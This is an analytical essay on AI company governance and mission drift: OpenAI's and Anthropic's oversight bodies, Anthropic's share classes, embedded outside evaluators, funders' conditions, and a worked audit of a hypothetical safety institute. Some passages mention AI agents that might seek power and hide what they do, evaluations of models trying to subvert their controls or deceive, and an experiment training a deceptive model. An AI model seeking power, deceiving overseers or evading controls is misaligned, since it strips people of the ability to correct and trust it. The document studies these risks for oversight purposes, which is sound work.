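Christiano gave two reasons why he thought the danger had become acute. The first was that AI may soon do AI research without people, so that each improvement in training yields more and better automated researchers. He thought that algorithms could improve more within six months of full automation than they had in the nearly ten years since the transformer. He called his forecast of when automation will come extremely uncertain, and thought it could take anywhere from several months to several years. The second reason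 was that developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which might lead the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. He thought recent incidents had shown that this risk is more than theoretical.

He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and stressed that these were subjective beliefs. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk substantially if it did what the situation required. He did not think that OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to make the risk acceptable, and he did not present his joining as an endorsement of OpenAI's practices.

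Much of the danger Christiano described could arise while a company is using an unreleased model to speed up its own research. Delaware's conditions let the committee oversee safety practices during development as well as deployment, but the strongest measure they specify is halting a release. A committee worried about automated research would need to know how the company uses its models internally and have the authority to restrict that use.

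Christiano also wrote that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. Aprill pointed out that this is difficult because companies don't have to publish much about how they govern themselves. The committee could help by reporting how often it has demanded changes and whether managers complied.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to protect its mission, as an independent body of five trustees whom it has tried to insulate from any financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which mainly gives it the power to elect and remove certain directors.

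The trust was originally due to gain the right to elect three of Anthropic's five directors by May 2027, or eight months after the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* estimated that Anthropic had passed $6 billion by the first half of 2024. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the trust has had the right to elect four of seven directors since February 2026.

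The trust has been slow to use its rights. Kingston, a business ethics professor, notes that its appointees became a majority of the board only on 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined. One of its four appointees resigned in May. The seat was still empty on 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026). The vacancy left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by stockholders. Under the charter then in force, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. For at least four months, the trust's directors could not have outvoted Amodei and the other two stockholder-elected directors, although the trust was entitled to a majority. A deadline for filling vacancies would have prevented this.

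Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, and trustees have since chosen their own successors. They must tell a committee of the company's board before making an appointment. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. In October 2026 one of the five places was empty. The four trustees were Neil Shah, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

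Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust still looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The trustees' careers support this view. But trustees can consult specialists, and people with established reputations elsewhere may find it easier to stand up to a chief executive. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, called the arrangement a gamble on the character of these few people.

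Stockholders could also bypass the trustees. In the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), lawyers who had advised Anthropic explained that the trust was subject to a supermajority of stockholders, to protect stockholders' interests. The required share would grow over time, because the need for commitment would increase as the technology became more powerful. This is a sensible design for an experiment, since investors can correct an early mistake more easily than a late one. But it also makes the trust easiest to remove in its early years, before the trustees have much practice using their powers.

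The provision was hard for outsiders to examine. In the October 2026 post, loops found nothing in the company's charter that would let stockholders override the trust. Converting the trust's stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes of stock. From this, loops concluded that any mechanism for dissolving the trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

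### The founders' share

In September 2026 Anthropic asked its stockholders to give its seven co-founders voting control over most corporate matters, as The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported. The company filed the prospectus for its initial public offering, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October, and its shares began trading in November. The new structure has five classes of common stock.

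| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public and other ordinary stockholders | 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
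| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |

The general votes elect the other three directors, so the founders can choose all three. Anthropic cannot dilute the founders' 50.1% by issuing more stock. If most of the founders do not agree on how to cast their votes, the votes are split in the same proportions as those of the Class A stockholders. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders' share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained at the company for 90 days. The trust's share does not expire.

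Zinner reports that one of the trust's four seats on the seven-member board needs a further approval. Four is the smallest possible majority, so whoever gives that approval could prevent the trust from choosing a majority of the board.

Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Stokel-Walker likewise writes that changing the structure needs substantial agreement from several parties. In 2023, by contrast, the failsafe against the trustees was a supermajority of stockholders. Amazon holds 14.6% of the stock and Google 13.4%, but their shares carry no votes on general matters. Even together, the Class A stockholders cannot outvote the founders on those matters. The trust is now safer from outside investors but depends more on the goodwill of the people who run the company.

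Whether that is an improvement depends largely on the founders. They have each pledged to give away 80% of their stock, which should weaken their financial motive but does not remove it. Lichtenberg puts each founder's holding at about 240 million shares. At the 20 November price of $88.91, those shares were worth about $21 billion, and the fifth that each founder would keep was worth about $4 billion. Founders may also overrule a trust for non-financial reasons, such as a belief that the trustees have misjudged a risk.

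The employees' role is harder to predict. If the founders need employees' support to overrule the trust, those who care about the mission can protect it by refusing, but those who fear for the value of their stock may side with management, as OpenAI's employees did in 2023. Anthropic's employees also have a formal vote, which they can use without threatening to leave.

### No clause against capability research

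None of these rules limits capability research. Anthropic's prospectus gives its purpose as responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. That purpose includes building advanced AI, although a director could argue that responsible development sometimes means stopping. OpenAI's charter requires it to stay at the frontier. Either company could spend nearly all its research budget on capabilities without clearly breaching its stated purpose.

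The guardians do not make research decisions either. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus expressly denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for managers to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. Under the charter that loops examined, Anthropic had to give the trust advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. That protection, like the OpenAI committee's power to halt a release, applies to a model after training.

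If Anthropic's managers moved half of the safety teams' computing power to a project for training models faster, they would not break any rule about the company's purpose or its shares. The trustees could complain to the four directors they had elected, who could together outvote the other three and order the managers to reverse the decision. If one of the four disagreed, the trust could replace that director, though one of the four seats requires further approval. The founders and employees might then overrule the trust. If the same thing happened at OpenAI, the foundation could replace the company's directors. The safety committee could also demand changes to safety procedures, but its members would first have to decide that moving the computing power was a safety matter.

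At both companies, people who disliked the decision would have to persuade others that it was unwise, whereas a scope limit like the one drafted for the imaginary Institute would let them point to a breach. The companies' safety policies come closer to such limits because they set conditions for models with dangerous abilities, but each company writes its own policy and can revise it.

Control of the board is still useful, because no written rule can anticipate every decision, and directors who take the mission seriously can refuse things that no clause forbids. But a trust or a nonprofit parent is not evidence that a company separates safety research from capability work.

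### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to shed their social commitments. Suppose a company's shares trade at $100 and a bidder offers $110 because it plans to close an expensive safety programme. A stockholder with 1,000 shares would rather keep the programme, but her decision almost certainly won't change whether the bid succeeds, and she gains $10,000 by selling. If everyone reasons this way, the bid succeeds even though most stockholders dislike the plan. Managers who expect such a bid may close the programme first to keep the share price up. Hart and Zingales add that many directors wrongly believe the law requires them to maximize stockholders' returns.

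The proposed remedies include protective clauses in the charter, shares with unequal voting rights, and boards like those of charitable foundations. Anthropic has adopted a version of each. A hostile bidder could buy every Class A share without gaining control of the company, so the process in the example would not work there.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, published in 2025, argues that such remedies target the wrong people, because taking votes from stockholders does not restrain the staff and suppliers who own equity. The chapter predicts that governance tools will keep failing to prevent drift at both companies.

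The chapter's description of suppliers fits better since Anthropic's share offering. Seven companies bought $26 billion of stock in a private sale alongside the offering, and five of them, including Google, NVIDIA and Broadcom, already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity. Their new shares carry no general voting rights, but Zinner explains that their contracts determine when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment. There is no evidence that a supplier has used these contractual rights to influence research.

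The record at OpenAI partly supports the theory. The events of 2023 fit it closely, and the profit cap is gone. But in 2025 the attorneys general obtained stronger protections than OpenAI had first proposed, so an outside enforcer with no equity can counter the drift towards profit. That drift is also different from drift towards capability work. A company might make more money by selling reliable models to hospitals than by training the most capable model. For frontier developers the two usually go together, because customers pay for more capable models, but someone would have to measure how each company divides its research to know how far it has drifted towards capability work.

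### Ben & Jerry's risk

*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, which appeared on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance in May 2026, is about conflict between a mission guardian and the business it oversees. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to leave the social mission to an independent board, but Unilever owned nearly everything needed to carry that mission out. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. Unilever then sold the Israeli business to a local licensee, and the board sued Unilever.

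Fortune reports that the paper presents Anthropic as a better model than OpenAI, though not because Anthropic has resolved this conflict. Both companies are public benefit corporations with a body that guards the mission. The important difference is that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust, while OpenAI's investors have no such power over the foundation.

Investors' power to terminate the trust is its greatest weakness, but a guardian that investors can remove through a difficult, clearly defined process may be better protected than one whose powers look absolute. Investors who know they can remove a reckless guardian may provide money on better terms and have less reason to attack it in other ways. A guardian they can't remove may face years of lawsuits, or pressure to renegotiate the whole arrangement, which is what Fortune's interviewee expected at OpenAI.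 This argument is plausible but rests on few cases, and Anthropic's investors had not used their power before the founders' share changed who could overrule the trust.

The comparison with Ben & Jerry's also has limits. If its independent board made a mistake, Unilever lost some sales, but an AI company's guardian that wrongly permits a dangerous system may harm people who own no stock in the company and cannot undo the decision. This is a reason to make the guardian harder to remove than an investor would like.

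### Commercial strength as a safety argument

Both companies argue that commercial success helps them achieve their missions, because revenue pays for experiments on large models and a leading company can influence regulation and industry practice. Both have also tied funding for charitable or public-benefit work directly to the value of the company. OpenAI's foundation owns a quarter of the business, so it has more to spend on its charitable work as the business grows. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into its Public Benefit Fund. The shares were worth about $75 billion at the 20 November price.

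A larger charity doesn't necessarily make AI safer, however. If faster capability work doubles the fund's value but also brings a dangerous system a year closer, the extra money helps only if someone can use it to reduce the danger in the time that remains.

The argument about influence is stronger. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to a less careful competitor. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will not slow frontier development by itself, only as part of an industry-wide effort. He summarises the core of its business plan as having AI improve AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. This position is coherent, but it means that the company's plan depends on the process Christiano considers most dangerous, and that its willingness to slow that process depends on its competitors.

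Anthropic's commercial success has also created obligations. The company expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and the private sale, more than the $70.7 billion in contractual payments due in the twelve months after September 2026. But its longer-term commitments total roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. To meet them, it must earn far more or raise more capital, and customers and investors will both expect more capable models. A trust that wanted to slow capability research would have to find a way to pay for computing power that Anthropic has already ordered.

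## Detecting and correcting drift

**Mission drift** is an organisation's gradual movement away from its stated purpose. It rarely begins with a board vote to change that purpose. Instead, a project changes direction after approval, a customer asks for a useful feature, or someone leaves and the replacement has other interests. Each change can be sensible, but after a few years the organisation may be doing work that its founders would have refused to fund. To notice drift, a board, funder or outsider has to regularly compare all of the organisation's work with its stated purpose.

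### Five indicators and their faults

The most direct evidence of drift is how an organisation divides its staff and computing power. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests that outside groups could use public sources to estimate a company's researcher headcount and how it divides its computing power. Both figures depend on how work is labelled. Someone on an "alignment" team may spend half the week improving a product, so records of how researchers spend their time, which the paper also proposes, are better evidence. Headcount will also become a less useful measure as AI agents do more of the research. Computing power understates research that needs little of it, since one large training run can use more than a group of theorists uses in a year.

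If the headline metric in a safety institute's annual report used to be the share of attacks its methods stopped and is now the number of downloads, the institute's priorities have probably changed. But drift can also go unnoticed when the metric stays the same, because many safety scores rise with general capabilities.

An organisation's sources of income show whom it has to please. A rising share of income from developers matters more at a research institute that used to live on grants than at an outside evaluator, which may properly charge developers fees. The indicator is of little use for a frontier developer. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months. Nearly all of it depends on having capable models, so a change in the sources of income would hardly reveal further drift.

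A reviewer can also ask who uses the results. Use by a capability team is ambiguous evidence of drift, because safety researchers want developers to adopt their techniques, so the reviewer has to find out what the team used the results for.

Staff departures are the hardest indicator to interpret. Fortune (2024) named eight researchers who left OpenAI after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, the leaders of its Superalignment team, resigned that May. Leike and one of the eight, John Schulman, went to Anthropic. Anyone who treated a move to a frontier developer as a move towards capability work would have counted both, although Leike had left OpenAI complaining that safety had lost out to "shiny products".

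*Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends using its metrics in combination because each has different weaknesses. Measures of drift should be combined for the same reason. For example, a falling share of safety staff is stronger evidence of drift if income from developers is rising at the same time.

### The promise to the Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI publicly promised its new Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that the team never received anything close to that amount. It got a much smaller allocation in the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

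One of these people said that OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1–2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. If the team had received 2% in the first year, that would have been a tenth of what the most generous reading required, but enough to satisfy the least generous. According to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, a later New Yorker investigation found that the team had received 1–2%.

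Nobody could test the least generous reading, because OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, before the fourth year, and reassigned its roughly 25 members. Goldman (2024) described the change as folding the team into broader research efforts, so a count of safety staff might have shown no fall. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended a shift towards testing models in development and away from theory about future ones, which is a legitimate research choice but doesn't explain the missing chips.

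Five of Kahn's sources said the trouble got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, while another said the team had been short of chips from the beginning. All the sources spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs or equity. OpenAI's exit agreements let it take back the equity of former staff who criticised it. Altman said he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company was changing it. Staff are often the first to notice drift, so a funder should ask to see an organisation's exit agreements.

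OpenAI could have written a promise that someone could check:

> Each quarter the team shall receive at least the chip-hours listed in Schedule B. The finance department shall send the usage log to a board committee. Any shortfall carries over to the next quarter, and the commitment survives any reorganisation of the team.

### Mechanize

In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett announced Mechanize, a company whose goal is to automate all work. It builds simulated workplaces where developers can train and test AI agents. All three founders came from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that Besiroglu had helped to found. Epoch studies trends in AI, and many safety researchers rely on its forecasts.

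Some people in AI safety felt betrayed. Donors worried about AI risk had paid for much of Epoch AI's research, and the critics thought those donations had also paid for the expertise and reputation that the founders were now using to speed up AI. The critics were already wary because OpenAI had funded Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, and Epoch AI disclosed this only about six weeks after releasing the benchmark.

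The founders replied that automation would bring enormous economic growth and higher living standards. They had not hidden their doubts about the more alarming forecasts. Epoch AI's stated purpose was to inform people about the course of AI, and it had never promised to slow AI down. On that view, three people with their own opinions had left Epoch AI, and the organisation itself had not drifted.

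No scope limit could have stopped them, and some jurisdictions, including California, don't enforce most non-compete agreements. Funders should expect that a grant that trains people to understand which trends drive AI progress will sometimes train founders of capability companies, because that knowledge is useful both to regulators and to anyone who wants to build AI faster. A grant agreement can, however, forbid late disclosure of a developer's funding.

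### Reviewing the portfolio every year

An annual review is the cheapest check. The board lists every project with its staff time, computing power and cost, and asks people outside the projects to reclassify each one. They should use the written criteria from the first year and not see the current labels. Otherwise the meaning of "safety" can shift along with the work, and every report will show no change.

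A small organisation can limit close examination to its three most expensive projects, every project whose design has changed, and a few others chosen at random. Without the random choices, managers will learn which projects won't be examined.

Such a review finds projects that changed after approval. It is worse at finding drift when the board has drifted too, since the board chooses the reviewers and decides whether to act. In that case, a funder or an outsider has to press for correction.

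### Funders' conditions

Some funders' rules exclude capability work. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation opened a $20 million programme on safe learning systems, partly funded by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest funder of AI safety research. The programme excluded proposals that would improve safety mainly as a by-product of better performance on ordinary tasks. The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that Hendrycks directs, gives researchers free time on its compute cluster, but only for safety projects that do not mainly raise general capabilities.

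These clauses apply the rule against capabilities externalities when funding is awarded. Open Philanthropy's $40 million call for technical proposals in 2025 relied more on a list of 21 research areas. A list is easier for applicants to follow, but it doesn't prevent work on a listed topic from advancing capabilities.

The owner of a computing cluster can see how much computing each project uses and can withdraw access the same day. A grantmaker that pays the full grant in advance can do little except refuse the next application. A grantmaker can gain some of the same control by paying in instalments and making each one depend on a fresh classification of the project.

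Even a well-enforced clause may only move capability work to another budget. Suppose an institute has $4 million restricted to safety and $4 million in unrestricted money, all of which it spends on safety. A funder adds $2 million restricted to safety, and the managers move $2 million of the unrestricted money to capability work. Safety spending is still $8 million. The institute can truthfully report to the funder that it spent the whole grant on safety, although the grant has in effect paid for capability research. Funders should therefore ask for spending figures for the whole organisation.

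### Outside reviewers at Anthropic

Frontier developers don't answer to a grantmaker, so outsiders have mostly had to trust the developers' own reports. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR had begun work under such terms. The fullest press account of them is a Japanese article by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. Six METR staff have company hardware, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. They cannot see customer data or legally privileged material. They normally cannot see the models' architecture either, because they may also work with competitors, but Anthropic can approve exceptions. METR must keep the six apart from its other staff.

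Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing. It can demand the removal of information in agreed categories, and it makes the final decision on what falls into them. METR can say publicly what access it had. Other evaluators get less information, and those with the narrowest access need Anthropic's approval to publish.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tested these terms on a similar subject, how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a respectable reason, and a safety organisation might give it too, but it means that outsiders are least likely to see the evidence about capability research.

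The assessment covers the pace of research, not how much of that research serves safety. The published terms concern risk levels, incidents and whether safeguards work, and do not make METR responsible for assessing how much research serves safety. Amodei did say that embedded evaluators should verify a company's safety commitments. The Superalignment team had no such outsider to turn to, but if Anthropic promised its safety teams a fixed share of computing power, METR could presumably check the logs.

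### Outside reviewers at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, gave four organisations narrower jobs:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors.
- METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed in its largest reinforcement-learning run so far.
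- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks judging how well OpenAI's internal evaluations detect problems such as deception.
- Goodfire will use its interpretability tools to monitor and debug training runs.

All four jobs concern the models, and none covers how OpenAI divides its research. Goodfire's job even resembles mixed-purpose research, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers and debugging a training run can make the resulting model more capable as well as safer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought Goodfire's job looked like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined.

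OpenAI's restrictions are tighter than Anthropic's. Apollo Research cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. An outsider would learn from such conversations if a safety team was struggling to get chips. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of access exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

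Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states the pilot's terms openly. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides on requests for more access, and can ask Transluce to remove non-public information from the report. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But Transluce takes no payment, will list the requests OpenAI refused, and will send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's foundation. Because the committee can halt a release, giving it an unredacted report may do more good than publishing a redacted one.

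### Whether evaluators are too close

Some evaluators depend on a developer for money as well as access. Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic says in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. METR is in a stronger financial position. It reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

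Social ties are harder to avoid. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. METR shares a research centre with staff of AI companies, and it has acknowledged that some of its people have strong social ties to company employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors, if applied to METR, would probably force it to withdraw, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) makes a broader charge against the movement, which tries to do as much good as possible with its members' money and careers and has supplied much of AI safety's funding and staff. Williams thinks it has grown too close to the companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and wants humanists to lead instead.

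One reply is that few people without such ties know how to evaluate a frontier model, and that an outsider with deep access is still freer than a researcher on the company's payroll. METR's record partly supports this. In October it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic had a veto over that review, though it did not use it. Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's programme because nobody had forced the company to act, but insisted that it fell short of Altman's promise.

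Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that anyone is ready to "verify" or "audit" safety, because there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. The balance between safety and capability research is easier to audit in one respect, because a company already records who used which chips, but people disagree about how to classify the work. An evaluator with close ties to a company may still publish honest findings about what it examines. The ties are more likely to affect which questions it asks for access to investigate, and no published agreement so far covers the balance of research.

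### An audit of a 40-person institute

Suppose a safety institute has 40 staff, 30 of them researchers. Before seeing any figures, the board decides that any share that moves by 15 percentage points in two years needs a written explanation. An outside reviewer then collects the figures in the table, which are invented for this example. The table compares departures during the two-year audit period with departures in the two years before it.

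| Measure | At the start | Two years later | Triggers review? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers on safety, by the institute's labels | 21 of 30 (70%) | 20 of 30 (67%) | No |
| Researchers on safety, by outside classification | 21 of 30 (70%) | 13 of 30 (43%) | Yes |
| Chip-hours used for safety | 120,000 of 200,000 (60%) | 240,000 of 800,000 (30%) | Yes |
| Income from frontier developers | $0.8m of $8m (10%) | $4.2m of $12m (35%) | Yes |
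| Papers that report effects on capabilities | 9 of 12 (75%) | 4 of 16 (25%) | Yes |
| Leavers who joined capability teams | 1 of 6 (17%) | 4 of 8 (50%) | Yes |

A board that read only the first row would conclude that nothing had changed. The outside reviewers disagreed with the institute's labels for seven researchers. Five of the seven work on a project that began as a tool for spotting dangerous commands in coding agents' plans. A developer offered to pay for a version that also corrected ordinary mistakes, and the team now mostly produces training data for better coding agents. Nobody reclassified the project when its design changed. The same developer accounts for $3 million of the $3.4 million rise in income from developers, so the two warnings have the same cause. The reviewers could not agree on how to label the other two researchers' project, so it should count as mixed-purpose.

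The fall in safety's share of computing power, which looks like the most worrying change, has a harmless explanation. One experiment used 400,000 chip-hours to train a deceptive model and test whether standard safety methods would remove the deception. Most of those hours went on ordinary training, so the institute logged them as mixed-purpose. Excluding the experiment, safety used 240,000 of 400,000 chip-hours, or 60%, the same share as before. The reviewer should accept this explanation only after checking that the written plan came before the training run, that the model never left the institute, and that the extra computing stopped when the experiment did.

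The departures prove little. If one leaver in six normally joins a capability team, four or more out of eight would do so by chance about 3% of the time. If the normal rate is one in three, this would happen about 26% of the time. Six earlier departures are too few to tell which rate is right. The reviewer should interview the people who left, since several may have worked on the coding project or left because of it.

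### Remedies

The board should start with the mildest remedy that would work and move down the list if it fails.

1. **Reclassify the project.** The institute stops counting the five researchers as safety staff and corrects its reports to funders. This costs almost nothing, and funders can then decide for themselves.
2. **Change the design.** The team goes back to flagging dangerous commands and stops producing training data. It also runs the capability tests missing from its papers.
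3. **Freeze its growth.** The project gets no new staff or computing power until two outside reviewers agree that it has returned to its purpose.
4. **Give up the income.** The institute lets the developer's contract end. That would cost it $3 million, a quarter of its income, so it may need a year to find other money or reduce its spending.
5. **Close the project or let it go.** The team can leave and form a company, without the institute's name or unpublished methods. The board should expect a separate company to do the capability work faster, and should prefer closure if the staff would accept other projects.
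6. **Replace the managers.** This is the right response if they knew that the labels were wrong and kept using them. If the board refuses, outsiders need the legal powers that the founders gave them.
7. **Return the money.** Suppose a donor gave $2 million for safety research, and the institute spent $600,000 of it on the coding project after the change and has $500,000 left. The donor could reclaim $1.1 million under a grant agreement that provides for it. Reclaiming the full $2 million might close the institute, including the work of the 13 researchers who never drifted, so the agreement should let the donor send the recovered money to another safety group and leave properly spent funds alone.
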